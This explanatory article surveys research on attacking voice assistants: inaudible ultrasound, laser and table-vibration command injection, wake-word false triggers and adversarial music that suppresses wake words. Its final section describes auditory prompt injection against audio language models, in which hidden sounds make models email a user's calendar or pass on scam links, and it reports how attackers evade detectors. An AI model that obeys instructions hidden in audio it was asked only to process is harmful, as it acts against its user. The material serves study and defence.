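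*B* · *a* · cos(2π · 400*t*) + (*B* · *a*²/4) · cos(2π · 800*t*)

If *a* is 0.8, the unwanted tone has a fifth of the amplitude of the wanted one.

The squared term also mixes the many tones in speech with each other, so the copy is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues compared recordings of the word "Hey" using the kind of features that recognisers compute. The recording sent by ultrasound differed from the original by 7.6 on their scale, while one played aloud differed by 3.1. They write that recognisers usually accept differences below 8.

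Squaring also makes the command fade quickly with distance. If the ultrasound's amplitude at the microphone halves, the recovered command's amplitude falls to a quarter. In open space, each doubling of the distance therefore weakens the command by about 12 dB, compared with 6 dB for ordinary speech, and the air also absorbs some of the ultrasound.

### Why a better recogniser does not help

The recogniser makes no mistake in these attacks, unlike in those on DeepSpeech and Kaldi. The signal that reaches it contains a spoken command, which anyone who played back the device's recording would also hear. The fault is in the hardware, so training the recogniser to resist perturbations gives no protection. A recogniser that copes better with distorted speech might even accept more of these commands. Software can still help through a separate check on where the sound came from, which looks for traces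 that the ultrasound leaves in the recording.

Checks on the speaker's voice still apply, because the device receives the command as speech. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri, Apple's assistant, on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke the phone. They could also splice the wake phrase together from other words in the same voice, taking "Hey" from "he" and "cake". Neither test used a real owner's voice, so the results are little evidence of how often a stranger's voice would pass.

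### Ultrasound through the air

DolphinAttack worked on nearly all of the 16 kinds of device that Zhang and colleagues tried, but the distance it worked over varied widely. They used a laboratory ultrasonic loudspeaker, level with the microphone and pointed straight at it, in an office with background noise of about 55 dB. The ultrasound measured 125 dB at 10 cm. They counted a command as successful only if the device transcribed every word correctly. When measuring how far away commands worked, they first woke the device by hand.

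| Device | Greatest distance for a command | Greatest distance for the wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| iPad mini 4 | 92 cm | 51 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 5s | 7.5 cm | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

The Apple devices all ran Siri, so most of the variation between them probably comes from their microphones and circuits. The Echo carried out the command "Open the back door" when it was sent from across a small table. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) attacked an Echo and an Android phone from 2 to 3 metres away.

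Background noise made commands less likely to work, especially longer ones. In simulated café noise, an Apple Watch accepted "Turn on airplane mode" in 80% of trials. In street noise, it accepted that command in only 30% of trials but still accepted "Hey Siri" in 90%.

An attacker cannot reach further just by turning up the volume, because loudspeakers are non-linear too, and at high power they start to play the command audibly. One solution is to divide the signal among many loudspeakers, each playing a narrow band of its frequencies. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), such an array reached Alexa and Google's assistant from 7.6 metres. However, several ultrasonic sources playing together can create audible by-products that may give the attack away, according to the same review.

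An array of loudspeakers is also hard to carry discreetly. Zhang and colleagues built a portable attack device around a phone, but its range was only 27 cm, even with an amplifier. When its carrier frequency was too close to the audible range, it sounded like crickets. Work on smaller equipment has continued, for example in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025).

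An attacker sending commands through the air needs special equipment and a fairly clear path to the microphone, usually from within the same room. The victim doesn't hear the command but may hear the assistant's reply or see the screen light up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first send commands to lower the volume and dim the screen.

### Near-ultrasound from the victim's own loudspeaker

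An attacker can use a television, laptop or phone as the transmitter by getting it to play the right sound. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) used frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce and most adults barely hear. Some young people can hear these frequencies and might notice an attack.

This band is only 6 kHz wide, too narrow for ordinary amplitude modulation, which places one copy of the speech above the carrier and another below it, as with the tones at 30.4 and 29.6 kHz in the example. If the speech takes up 6 kHz, the two copies need 12 kHz, and part of the lower one becomes audible. Xia and colleagues therefore sent only one copy. The microphone's squared term still recovers the command, with slightly different distortion.

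In the first form of the attack, a device attacks itself through its own loudspeaker, for instance when a phone runs a malicious app. The attacker has very little time to play a command, because an assistant mutes its loudspeaker or turns it down soon after the wake word. The shortest delay the team measured was 0.77 seconds. The command "open the door" still fit when it was sped up, and an iPhone XR carried it out.

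The assistant's spoken reply can reveal this form of attack. On iPhones, Siri's voice had its own volume setting, so the attacker could silence the reply and keep playing commands. Alexa and Google Assistant used one volume setting for all sound, so turning down the reply would also have turned down the attack. A first-generation Echo Dot obeyed commands from its own loudspeaker but answered aloud, while two Google Home speakers did not respond to commands from their own loudspeakers.

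In the second form, one device attacks another, so neither the time limit nor the shared volume matters. An attacker can first tell the target to turn down its volume. Xia and colleagues measured the greatest distance at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded. A Samsung television could attack the Echo Dot from 3.5 metres and a Google Home from 3.2 metres, far enough for many living rooms. It could attack an iPhone XR from only 35 cm. The team attributes such differences to the phone's voice check, which tolerates less distortion. Attacks from small loudspeakers had a much shorter range, and the Echo Dot had to be within 6 cm of the iPhone.

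The attacker doesn't have to be near the home, but has to persuade somebody to install an app, open a web page or play a video. A device could attack itself only at a volume of 70% or more. Loud programme sound can drown out the signal, so Xia and colleagues recommend placing it in a silent passage. MP3 compression, which discards very high frequencies, stopped the attack on Siri but not on Alexa or Google's assistant, because their wake words need less bandwidth. With a phone 25 cm from its target, 90% of commands worked in office noise but only 40% in café noise.

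### Laser light

Microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues aimed a laser at a microphone's small sound opening and varied the laser's brightness in step with a recording. The microphone's electrical output followed the brightness as if it were sound.

The researchers opened a microphone to find out why it responds to laser light. Light falling on the chip behind the moving plate releases a small electric current, which the circuit processes as if it came from the plate. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy removed that signal, but shining the laser on the plate still produced one. They suspect that the light makes the plate vibrate. With either effect, the recogniser receives an ordinary command, as it does with ultrasound.

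The researchers tested 17 devices, including speakers, cameras, phones and a thermostat. A distance counted only if the device recognised four different commands, including "Open the garage door", three times in a row. The weaker laser had a power of 5 milliwatts, the same as a legal laser pointer, and the stronger one had 60 milliwatts. Plus signs mark distances where the corridor was too short to test any farther.

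| Device | Laser-pointer power | Stronger laser |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 70 m | 50+ m |
| Echo Dot, third generation | not tested | 50+ m |
| Google Home Mini | not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | not tested | 5 m |

A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. These tests favoured the attacker, because the team turned the devices so that their microphones faced the beam.

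In a more realistic test between two buildings, the researchers aimed a laser about as strong as a laser pointer from a bell tower at a Google Home 75 metres away. The speaker was standing upright on a fourth-floor windowsill, and it accepted a command through closed double glazing on a windy night. No ultrasound attack described here came close to that range, and a closed window greatly weakens ultrasound.

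The laser needs a clear line to the microphone, so moving a speaker away from the window or drawing a thick curtain prevents the attack. Aiming it required a telescope, a long lens and a tripod. A wider and more powerful beam could cover a whole speaker without careful aiming, but worked only up to about 10 metres. Phones and watches are harder targets because people carry them and the tested phones needed more light.

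A resident might notice the attack by seeing the spot of light on the speaker or its indicator lights, or by hearing the reply. Infrared light leaves no visible spot, but Sugawara and colleagues tested it only from 30 cm because of the danger to people's eyes. An attacker can quieten the reply by first sending a command to turn down the volume. The indicator lights still come on, and the attacker can watch them through a telescope to see whether the command worked.

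Phones checked the owner's voice only for the wake word. The researchers trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice, and on each device at least one of 18 ready-made synthetic voices passed this check. A man's voice could then give the command. Smart speakers at the time did not check whose voice gave commands such as unlocking a door.

### Ultrasound through a table

Sound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small vibrating disc to the underside of a table. The vibrations spread through the tabletop in every direction and reached the microphone of a phone lying on it, where the same squared term recovered the command. The attack needed no line of sight and worked even with other objects on the table.

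The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones placed 30 cm from the disc, whether face up or face down. The two exceptions, a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, showed very weak non-linear responses. Of the four types of table tested, metal, glass and medium-density fibreboard transmitted the commands well. On metal, the attack worked at 30 feet (9 metres), the length of the longest table the researchers could get.

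Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table, which let them hold a conversation with the assistant. They first told the phone to turn its volume down. In a quiet office, replies at the lowest volume settings were lost in the background noise beyond 50 to 100 cm, but the hidden microphone still picked them up. In one demonstration, the assistant read out a text message containing a login code. In another, the attacker phoned one of the owner's contacts and used a synthetic copy of the owner's voice to ask for a door code.

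This attack requires someone to enter the room beforehand and fix a device under the right table. The owner must then leave the phone on that table without using it. If the phone checks its owner's voice, the attacker also needs a recording or a convincing copy of that voice. Somebody might find the hardware, notice the phone vibrate or see its screen light up. One of the researchers told SciTechDaily that a tablecloth may be enough to block the signal, because soft fabric transmits the vibrations poorly.

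In a solid plate, different frequencies travel at different speeds, which smears the command. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation in which speed grows with the square root of frequency, so a component at 25 kHz travels about 12% faster than one at 20 kHz. The gap between their arrival times grows with distance. Yan and colleagues reduced the smearing by choosing a suitable type of wave and signal shape. SUAD tries to cancel it by distorting the command in the opposite way before sending it.

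To do this, the attacker needs to know how far away the phone is. Six microphones pick up the knock when the owner puts the phone down, and the attacker uses the differences in arrival time to locate it. On glass, the estimate was off by less than 2 cm on average at distances up to 60 cm. A speech model then combines the distance and the table's material with a copy of the owner's voice, made from about five seconds of speech.

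On six phones, from the Galaxy S6 to the Galaxy S24, SUAD woke the assistant in at least 89.8% of attempts (the median for each phone) and got commands carried out in at least 82.8%. SurfingAttack's median for waking the same phones never exceeded 74%. Liu and colleagues also measured the distance at which half of the commands still succeeded:

| Table material | SUAD | SurfingAttack, as tested by Liu and colleagues |
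|---|---|---|
| Wood | 158 cm | 110 cm |
| Glass | 145 cm | 95 cm |
| Plastic | 127 cm | 55 cm |
| Steel | 121 cm | 49 cm |
| Fibreboard | 113 cm | 45 cm |

SurfingAttack reached only 49 cm on steel here, compared with 9 metres on metal in the original study. The two teams used different tables, and Yan and colleagues tuned their signal to each phone, which may account for some of the gap. The 9-metre figure is a poor guide to the range an attacker could expect on an unfamiliar table. SUAD's results may also somewhat overstate its performance, because the team trained and tested it on the same table materials. With the stronger of two signals, the attack's success fell from 84% through a 10 mm wooden board to about 33% through 20 mm.

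Both studies tested the attack on phones. A smart speaker on a kitchen worktop might be just as vulnerable, but its rubber feet and the position of its microphones, often on top, could weaken the vibrations.

### Perturbations delivered by ultrasound

An attacker can also send an adversarial perturbation by ultrasound instead of a complete command. Zhejiang University's *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) presents an attack of this kind, called VRIFLE, which changes what a recogniser transcribes while the user is speaking. If *x*(*t*) is the user's speech and *δ*(*t*) the perturbation, the microphone's squared term brings the perturbation down into the audible band, and the recording becomes roughly

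*x*(*t*) + *B* · *δ*(*t*) + distortion

The recogniser then processes the combined signal as it would a doctored audio file. A user might say "turn on the lamp" and the recogniser might output "unlock the front door".

The perturbation does not have to be quiet, because nobody in the room can hear it. The researchers say that VRIFLE's perturbations sound like continuous rifle fire once the microphone has recovered them. The user has also just spoken to the assistant, so its light or reply raises no suspicion until it does the wrong thing.

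The attacker's calculation is harder, however, because the perturbation has to work without knowledge of what the user will say, how loudly or when, and it has to survive the microphone's distortion. The attack also depends on both a microphone that brings the ultrasound into the audible band and a recogniser that misreads the result. A more robust recogniser could therefore stop this attack, but it wouldn't stop a complete command sent the same way. A microphone that ignored ultrasound would stop both. Liu and colleagues use the same combination for defence, with a perturbation that garbles ultrasonic commands.

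### How manufacturers responded

Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford, the lock maker August and the microphone supplier Analog Devices before publishing. They stayed in contact with the companies' security teams and agreed on a November 2019 release date. Their paper suggests that manufacturers put an opaque barrier in front of the microphone or reject commands that reach only one of a device's several microphones, but it does not describe either as a change that any of them had made. Some microphone makers already covered the chip with dark resin, though this was uncommon in smart speakers, and the epoxy experiment suggests that resin alone would not be enough. Researchers were still proposing defenses in 2023, when *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* described a way to detect the laser's traces.

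A change in iPhone hardware made ultrasound attacks easier. Zhang and colleagues had praised the iPhone 6 Plus for having a microphone that resisted their attack. Xia and colleagues found that it resisted because its amplifier was weak, which kept its output proportional to the input up to about 115 dB. The iPhone X became non-linear at about 73 dB, a level an attacker can easily reach.

The weak amplifier also made the phone worse at detecting its owner's voice. When the researchers played "Hey Siri" at the level of a soft voice from 50 cm away, Siri activated in 10% of trials on the iPhone 6 Plus and in every trial on the iPhone X and XR. Xia and colleagues think this may be why Apple chose stronger amplifiers for later models. If so, the change that helped Siri detect quiet speech also made the phones easier to attack.

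The weakness was still present in 2025, when SUAD worked on a Galaxy S24, a phone released in 2024. The evidence on smart speakers is older and comes from Echo and Google Home models sold before Alexa+ and Gemini for Home existed. Many speakers of that age are still in use, and replacing their assistant with a newer language model does not change their microphones.

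## False wake-ups and silenced assistants

A hidden command usually has no effect until the wake-word detector activates the assistant. An attacker can also do harm by targeting the detector alone. A false wake-up makes a smart speaker record and upload speech that nobody addressed to it, while a missed wake word leaves the owner unable to use the assistant. *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2021) describes the detector as an assistant's first line of defence and its least complex part.

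### Scores and thresholds

The detector runs constantly on the device, so it has to be small. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to a first-generation Amazon Echo and found that its model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB. Such a model scores how closely a short window of recent sound resembles the wake word, then moves on to the next window. This Echo's scores ran from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.57 woke it. It treated scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and uploaded nothing.

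The scores in this table are invented, to show what happens when the threshold moves:

| Sound | Score | Threshold 0.43 | Threshold 0.57 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alexa", spoken nearby | 0.93 | wakes | wakes | wakes |
| "Alexa", called from the next room | 0.64 | wakes | wakes | **missed** |
| "Alexa", spoken over a running tap | 0.50 | wakes | **missed** | **missed** |
| "a lesson", on television | 0.59 | **false wake-up** | **false wake-up** | stays asleep |
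| "I messed up", on television | 0.46 | **false wake-up** | stays asleep | stays asleep |
| A barking dog | 0.05 | stays asleep | stays asleep | stays asleep |

No threshold classifies every row correctly, because "a lesson" scores higher than a real wake word spoken over a running tap. The maker can only choose which mistakes the speaker makes more often. Amazon's software lowered the threshold to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call, presumably because the device's own sound made the wake word harder to detect. This also made false wake-ups more likely. Google has let users adjust the sensitivity themselves since April 2020.

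Even a very accurate wake-word detector makes mistakes because it makes so many decisions. If it scores ten windows of audio a second, it scores 864,000 a day, so an error rate of one in a million would still cause nearly one false wake-up a day.

At the middle threshold, an attacker could wake the speaker by raising the score of "I messed up" by 0.12, or make it miss the call from the next room by lowering that call's score by 0.08. Either change should be easier than making a speech recogniser transcribe a whole sentence of the attacker's choosing.

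### Words that wake a speaker by mistake

In 2015, researchers found that Google's assistant on a phone mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google". Later teams automated the search for such phrases.

Mitev, Pazii and colleagues (2020) built LeakyPick, a device costing less than $40 that plays sounds in a home and monitors the network traffic of other devices. Because the traffic is encrypted, LeakyPick compares each device's traffic after a sound with its idle traffic, using a statistical test to judge whether the device has probably started to send audio. It detected audio transmissions from eight devices with 94% accuracy.

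The team also played dictionary words to an Echo Dot set to wake to "Alexa", and 89 other words woke it. In the last round of tests, 23 of them, including "mixer", "elixir" and "Electra", worked in all ten plays, while "Alexa" itself worked in nine. However, some of the words worked only in Google's synthetic voice and not when a person said them. The team also counted a word as soon as the Echo's light came on, which shows only that the small model on the device had accepted it.

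Amazon added a second check in 2017, in which a larger model in the cloud analyzes the same sound. If that model rejects the wake word, the cloud signals the Echo to stop sending audio, and any command that followed goes unanswered. An attacker therefore has to fool both models to get a command carried out, but only the smaller one on the Echo to make the light flash or the speaker upload a second or two of sound.

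*FakeWake* (2021) used a genetic algorithm to find made-up words that wake smart speakers. The algorithm tests a set of words on a speaker, keeps those that work best, combines parts of them, changes some sounds at random and repeats the process with the new words. It found 965 words that woke eight popular English and Chinese smart speakers, according to Mitev (2025), in *Information Leakage Attacks and Defenses in the IoT Domain*. Detectors retrained on such words rejected 97% of those the search had already found, but may do worse on new ones.

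Schönherr and colleagues predicted false wake words from a pronouncing dictionary. They measured how far a candidate is from the wake word by counting the speech sounds that someone would have to change:

distance = (*s* · *S* + *d* · *D* + *i* · *I*) ÷ *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of replaced, deleted and inserted sounds, *N* is the number of sounds in the wake word, and *s*, *d* and *i* are weights. "Alexa" has six sounds. Changing it to "a lesson" means deleting the "k" and adding an "n", so with every weight at 1 the distance is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. With the weights that best matched the speakers' behaviour, an added sound counted less than a fifth as much as a deleted one. This helps explain why a longer phrase that contains something like the wake word, such as "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon", can wake a speaker. Of the 100 dictionary words closest to "Computer", 32 woke the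 speaker.

However, false wake words do little to hide an attack. When Wang and colleagues repeated the genetic search in 2023, their best examples woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time and Bixby in 70% of attempts. But these examples sounded so much like the real wake words that listeners might have confused them, so an attacker would gain little over saying "Alexa".

### Television as an accidental attacker

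Schönherr and colleagues also placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and played them television shows, news and recorded speech. They played each 24-hour sample twice and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. In 13 days of English audio, they confirmed 99 sounds that an Echo Dot mistook for "Alexa", about one every three hours. Google's speaker had 16 false triggers and Apple's HomePod had 8, while a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana had 197. Most false triggers were speech that sounded like the wake word, but a car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa. Six hours of recorded noise without speech or music woke none of the speakers.

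The cloud check accepted about half of the false triggers, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's check accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television shows to seven speakers. The highest rate they reported was 0.95 false wake-ups an hour, from one Echo Dot, set to wake to "Echo", during the show *Riverdale*. The speaker with the most false wake-ups had only 54 distinct ones across two plays of all 134 hours.

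The two studies disagree about how repeatable false wake-ups are. Schönherr and colleagues found that about three quarters of the triggers for Amazon's and Google's speakers worked at least four times in ten, while Dubois and colleagues found that most triggers worked in fewer than a quarter of plays. Schönherr and colleagues excluded any sound that failed all ten replays, which probably explains part of the difference. A sound that scores close to the threshold can wake a speaker on one play and not on another, because the windows never fall on exactly the same part of a recording twice.

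### Broadcasts that woke many devices at once

The best-known public incidents involved ordinary speech, not adversarial audio. In 2014, an actor in a Microsoft advertisement gave a voice command to an Xbox, and consoles in viewers' homes responded. In January 2017, a news presenter in San Diego quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and viewers complained that their Echos then tried to order dollhouses. Three months later, an actor in a Burger King advertisement asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, so that viewers' speakers would read out a description of the burger. Google stopped its assistant from responding to the advertisement within hours, and Burger King then released altered versions.

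At a Meta event in September 2025, a live cooking demonstration of the company's smart glasses failed. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said afterwards that when the chef spoke the phrase that starts the glasses' live assistant, the assistant started on every pair of the company's Ray-Ban glasses in the building. Their requests then overloaded the server Meta was using for the demonstration.

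Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints, compact summaries of known recordings, to prevent this kind of mass activation. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined stored 50 fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's own current advertisements, and Amazon's cloud checked audio against a larger set. If somebody says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon's servers detect many identical wake-ups at once and signal the speakers to stop. This second check doesn't catch a recording that an attacker plays in a single home, because it doesn't cause many wake-ups at once.

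In a newer approach, Sowański and Leszczyński (2026) add a reasoning step after the wake word to separate commands from speech not meant for the assistant (*Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*). This step might have filtered out the San Diego presenter, who was only telling a story, but perhaps not the Burger King actor, who asked a genuine question. So far, they have tested the design on synthetic conversations.

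### Music that stops Alexa from responding

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, composed guitar-like music that stopped an Amazon Echo from recognising its wake word. They had no access to Amazon's model, but Amazon's researchers had published its design, so the team trained a copy and attacked that. A program adjusted the pitch and volume of each note to make the copy fail, using the same kind of search as earlier attacks on speech recognisers. The team included simulated room echoes, without which the music had no effect when played aloud.

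The attack transferred well to the real Echo, which responded to 92% of wake words without the music and 10% with it. The headline result is a fall in the F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0%. F1 combines the share of wake words detected with precision, the share of wake-ups that were genuine. The fall in response rate is the clearer result, because the reported precision of 11% would mean that most wake-ups were false, yet the researchers write that false wake-ups were uncommon.

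In a more detailed test, two people said "Alexa" at about 70 dB from 1.3 to 3.1 metres away, in a very quiet home. A laptop played the music from different distances and at different volumes. The table shows how many of 90 wake words still worked:

| Volume of the music | Laptop 1.4 m from the Echo | 1.9 m | 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dB | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 60 dB | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 50 dB | 15 | 22 | 25 |
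| 40 dB | 33 | 35 | 39 |

The Echo still responded to 264 of 270 wake words when real guitar music, random tunes or random notes played at 70 dB, so the adversarial music was not just drowning out the voice. The adversarial music had to be playing while the person spoke. When it started a second after the wake word, the Echo responded to all 90 wake words.

An attacker would therefore need a loudspeaker near the Echo that played audible music almost continuously. A television or second speaker under the attacker's control might work. The tests used one home, two voices and a 2019 detector, and the same music might not affect a newer detector. But Li and colleagues note that makers update wake-word models much less often than cloud recognisers, so an attack that works may keep working for longer.

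An attacker can also let the assistant wake up and then garble the command. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a single sound that disrupts any speech it is added to, so the attacker needn't know what the user will say. The sound caused commercial recognisers from Tencent, Alibaba and iFLYTEK to get at least half of the characters wrong in 60% to 84% of recordings. It also caused speaker-recognition models to attribute nearly every recording to one chosen person. The sound is conspicuous, with more than twice the amplitude of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −7 dB). The team did not test it on wake-word detectors.

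Mitev describes an attack on an Echo Dot that jams the user's speech with inaudible ultrasound and injects the attacker's own commands. When combined with a malicious skill that looks harmless, it lets the attacker take over the whole conversation without the user knowing.

### When a missed or false wake-up matters

Most false wake-ups are a nuisance. A speaker lights up, interrupts a film or answers a question that nobody asked.

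Some false wake-ups also compromise privacy. When the cloud rejected a false wake word, the Echo had already uploaded one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. When the cloud accepted it, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, the typical false wake-up lasted up to 4 seconds, depending on the speaker, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation. A speaker's light usually shows people in the room that it is recording. Schönherr and colleagues found one exception, a Xiaomi speaker that seemed to upload near misses without turning on its light.

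A silenced assistant is also normally a nuisance, because the owner can walk over to the light switch. It becomes a safety matter if someone relies on voice to call for help, for example after a fall. Repeating the wake word may overcome quiet music. In Li and colleagues' weakest setting, the Echo responded to 39 of 90 attempts, so five calls would give about a 94% chance of at least one response if the attempts were independent. With loud music close to the Echo, none of the 90 attempts worked, and calling again would probably not help. An injured person may also speak more quietly than the 70 dB used in the tests, which would make the wake word easier to suppress.

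## Hidden instructions to assistants built on language models

An assistant built on a language model can carry out almost any instruction its tools allow, including one hidden in a song or calendar entry that the user only asked about. Researchers have hijacked many such models with sound, mostly in simulated tests. The clearest demonstrations with real household devices used text instead.

### Why sound can act as an instruction

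A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that it represents as lists of numbers. An audio language model turns sound into similar lists and places them in the same sequence as the text. It then predicts its reply, one token at a time, from the whole sequence, which includes the maker's instructions, the user's request and any recording the user has supplied.

Suppose a user plays a voice note to an assistant and asks for a summary. The request is an instruction and the voice note is data, but nothing in the model's input reliably separates them. If a voice in the note asks the assistant to email the user's calendar, the model may send it. Without a separate speech recogniser, there may be no transcript for a filter to examine, and the attacker's instruction doesn't have to sound like speech.

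The model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a set format. Separate software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, where the model can use it in its next call. One planted sentence can therefore start a chain of calls that a fixed command list did not allow, such as looking up the week's appointments and then emailing them to a stranger.

In auditory prompt injection, the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to make a model break its own rules. An injection attacker controls only the recording, doesn't know what the user will ask, and must avoid alerting anyone listening.

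### How AudioHijack makes its sounds

The most thorough study of this attack is by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Their method, AudioHijack, is white-box. The attacker chooses how the model's reply should begin, for example by agreeing to email the calendar, and alters a recording until the model is likely to begin that way. A language model continues from what it has already written, so it then tends to do what it has just agreed to do. The search minimises

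loss + *α* · (audible change) + *β* · (missing attention)

The loss measures how unlikely the chosen reply is, as in the attacks on speech recognisers, and *α* and *β* set the weights of the other two terms.

Some audio language models give the attacker no slope to follow. They match each short stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and pass on only that entry's number. Suppose a stretch of sound has the value 0.40 and the codebook contains 0 and 1. The model chooses 0. If the attacker raises the value to 0.41, the model still chooses 0, so the loss stays the same and the attacker cannot tell which direction helps. AudioHijack replaces this choice with weights that favour nearer entries:

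weight of entry *k* = exp((*g*ₖ − *d*ₖ) ÷ *τ*) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all entries)

Here *d*ₖ is the distance to entry *k*, *g*ₖ is a random number and *τ* controls how evenly the weights are spread. With *τ* at 1 and the random numbers left out, raising the sound's value from 0.40 to 0.41 raises the weight of entry 1 from 0.450 to 0.455, which gives the attacker a slope to follow. AudioHijack uses the weights only when working backwards from the loss. To compute the reply, it still picks a single entry, as the model does in normal use.

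Yakura and Sakuma dealt with unknown rooms by averaging the loss over many rooms, and Chen and colleagues deal with unknown requests the same way, averaging over many typed and spoken ones. For each chosen reply, they trained the sound on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. On the model Voxtral-Mini, sounds trained on many requests worked for more than 77% of new requests, compared with 18% to 65%, depending on the goal, for sounds trained on just one typed and one spoken request.

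The search also steers the model's attention, the weight that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In failed attacks, the user's request received much more attention than the attacker's sound. The researchers therefore added the penalty max(*κ* − *W*, 0), where *W* is the average attention that the sound receives and *κ* is a minimum set by the attacker. The penalty is zero once *W* reaches *κ*. Adding the penalty raised success by up to 14 percentage points for sounds trained on many requests, and by 11 to 33 points for those trained on a single pair.

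AudioHijack disguises its changes to a recording as reverberation. It cuts the recording into frames of about a fifth of a second and convolves each frame with its own short impulse response. A search adjusts these responses, starting from the impulse response of a real room and penalising departures from it, so the result sounds like the same recording made somewhere with more echo.

The signal-to-noise ratio was around 29 to 30 dB, compared with 22 to 27 dB for a perturbation added in the usual way. But the researchers measured the difference from an echoing copy of the recording, not from the original, so the ratio ignores the added echo. They also ran no listening test, so only calculated measures of sound quality support Futurism's description of the sounds as "completely undetectable to the human ear".

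### What AudioHijack achieved

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 openly available models. In 13,000 trials, they tried to make the models claim that a recording was empty, refuse a request, state a falsehood, pass on a scam link or adopt a strange persona. The average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the goal. SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates of 15% to 42%. Its codebook has only 1,000 sound tokens, compared with more than 16,000 in similar models, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to adjust the sound.

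Three of the models could call tools. The table shows how often each model carried out the attacker's task correctly. Where it gives a range, the researchers tried two formats for the chosen reply.

| Attacker's task | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a web search | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

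The study's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from averaging such results over the three models. The calendar task, which needs two tool calls in a row, had the lowest average at 79%. Voxtral-Mini often stopped the chain by asking the user to confirm before it sent the email. The researchers had not yet added any defence.

They then tried the sounds on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from the French company Mistral. They had no access to these agents' parameters, but two were closely related to open models they had already attacked, and the third shared its audio encoder with one of those models. The agents misused tools in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success rate, because the researchers used only sounds that had already worked on the open models. Precise details transferred badly to the less closely related agent,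 which reproduced the attacker's link in only 14% of trials.

All the tests on commercial systems sent audio files through programming interfaces. The study reports no test over the air, and Chen and colleagues leave phones and smart speakers to future work. A real room would add its own echoes to the artificial ones and might well make the attack fail, since the training does not simulate playback in rooms. Some news coverage describes attacks that the paper does not report. Futurism opens with a background video that hijacks a smart speaker, and AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* says the team injected sound into a live voice chat.

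The results also do not show that AudioHijack would work on Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, whose parameters are not public. The researchers hijacked 13 models, including Google's open model Gemma-3n, but did not test whether sounds made for Gemma-3n also work on Gemini.

The attack is better suited to recordings that people give an assistant, such as a podcast to summarise. Altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording made Gemma-3n respond that it heard nothing in 58% of trials, and altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%. Preparing a sound took half an hour to two hours on two graphics processors.

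Simple defences had little effect. Warning the model about injected instructions and showing it examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most goals. Asking Voxtral-Mini to check its own replies caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. A detector that looked for unusual patterns in the model's attention caught 93%. When the attacker trained the sounds to draw less attention from the model, detection fell to 69% and the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

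Microsoft responded that the study tested the model directly, whereas products can add further protections. According to Futurism, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment.

### Commands spoken over the user's voice

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler, black-box attack. While the user is talking to the assistant, the attacker plays a second spoken command, disguised so that people miss it or don't understand it. The attacker boosts the command's quiet parts and compresses it to fit into the few seconds in which the assistant is listening. The command begins with a phrase that resembles a status message. Phrases announcing that the previous task was complete worked best, succeeding in 61% of trials, compared with 20% for phrases imitating the model's own reasoning.

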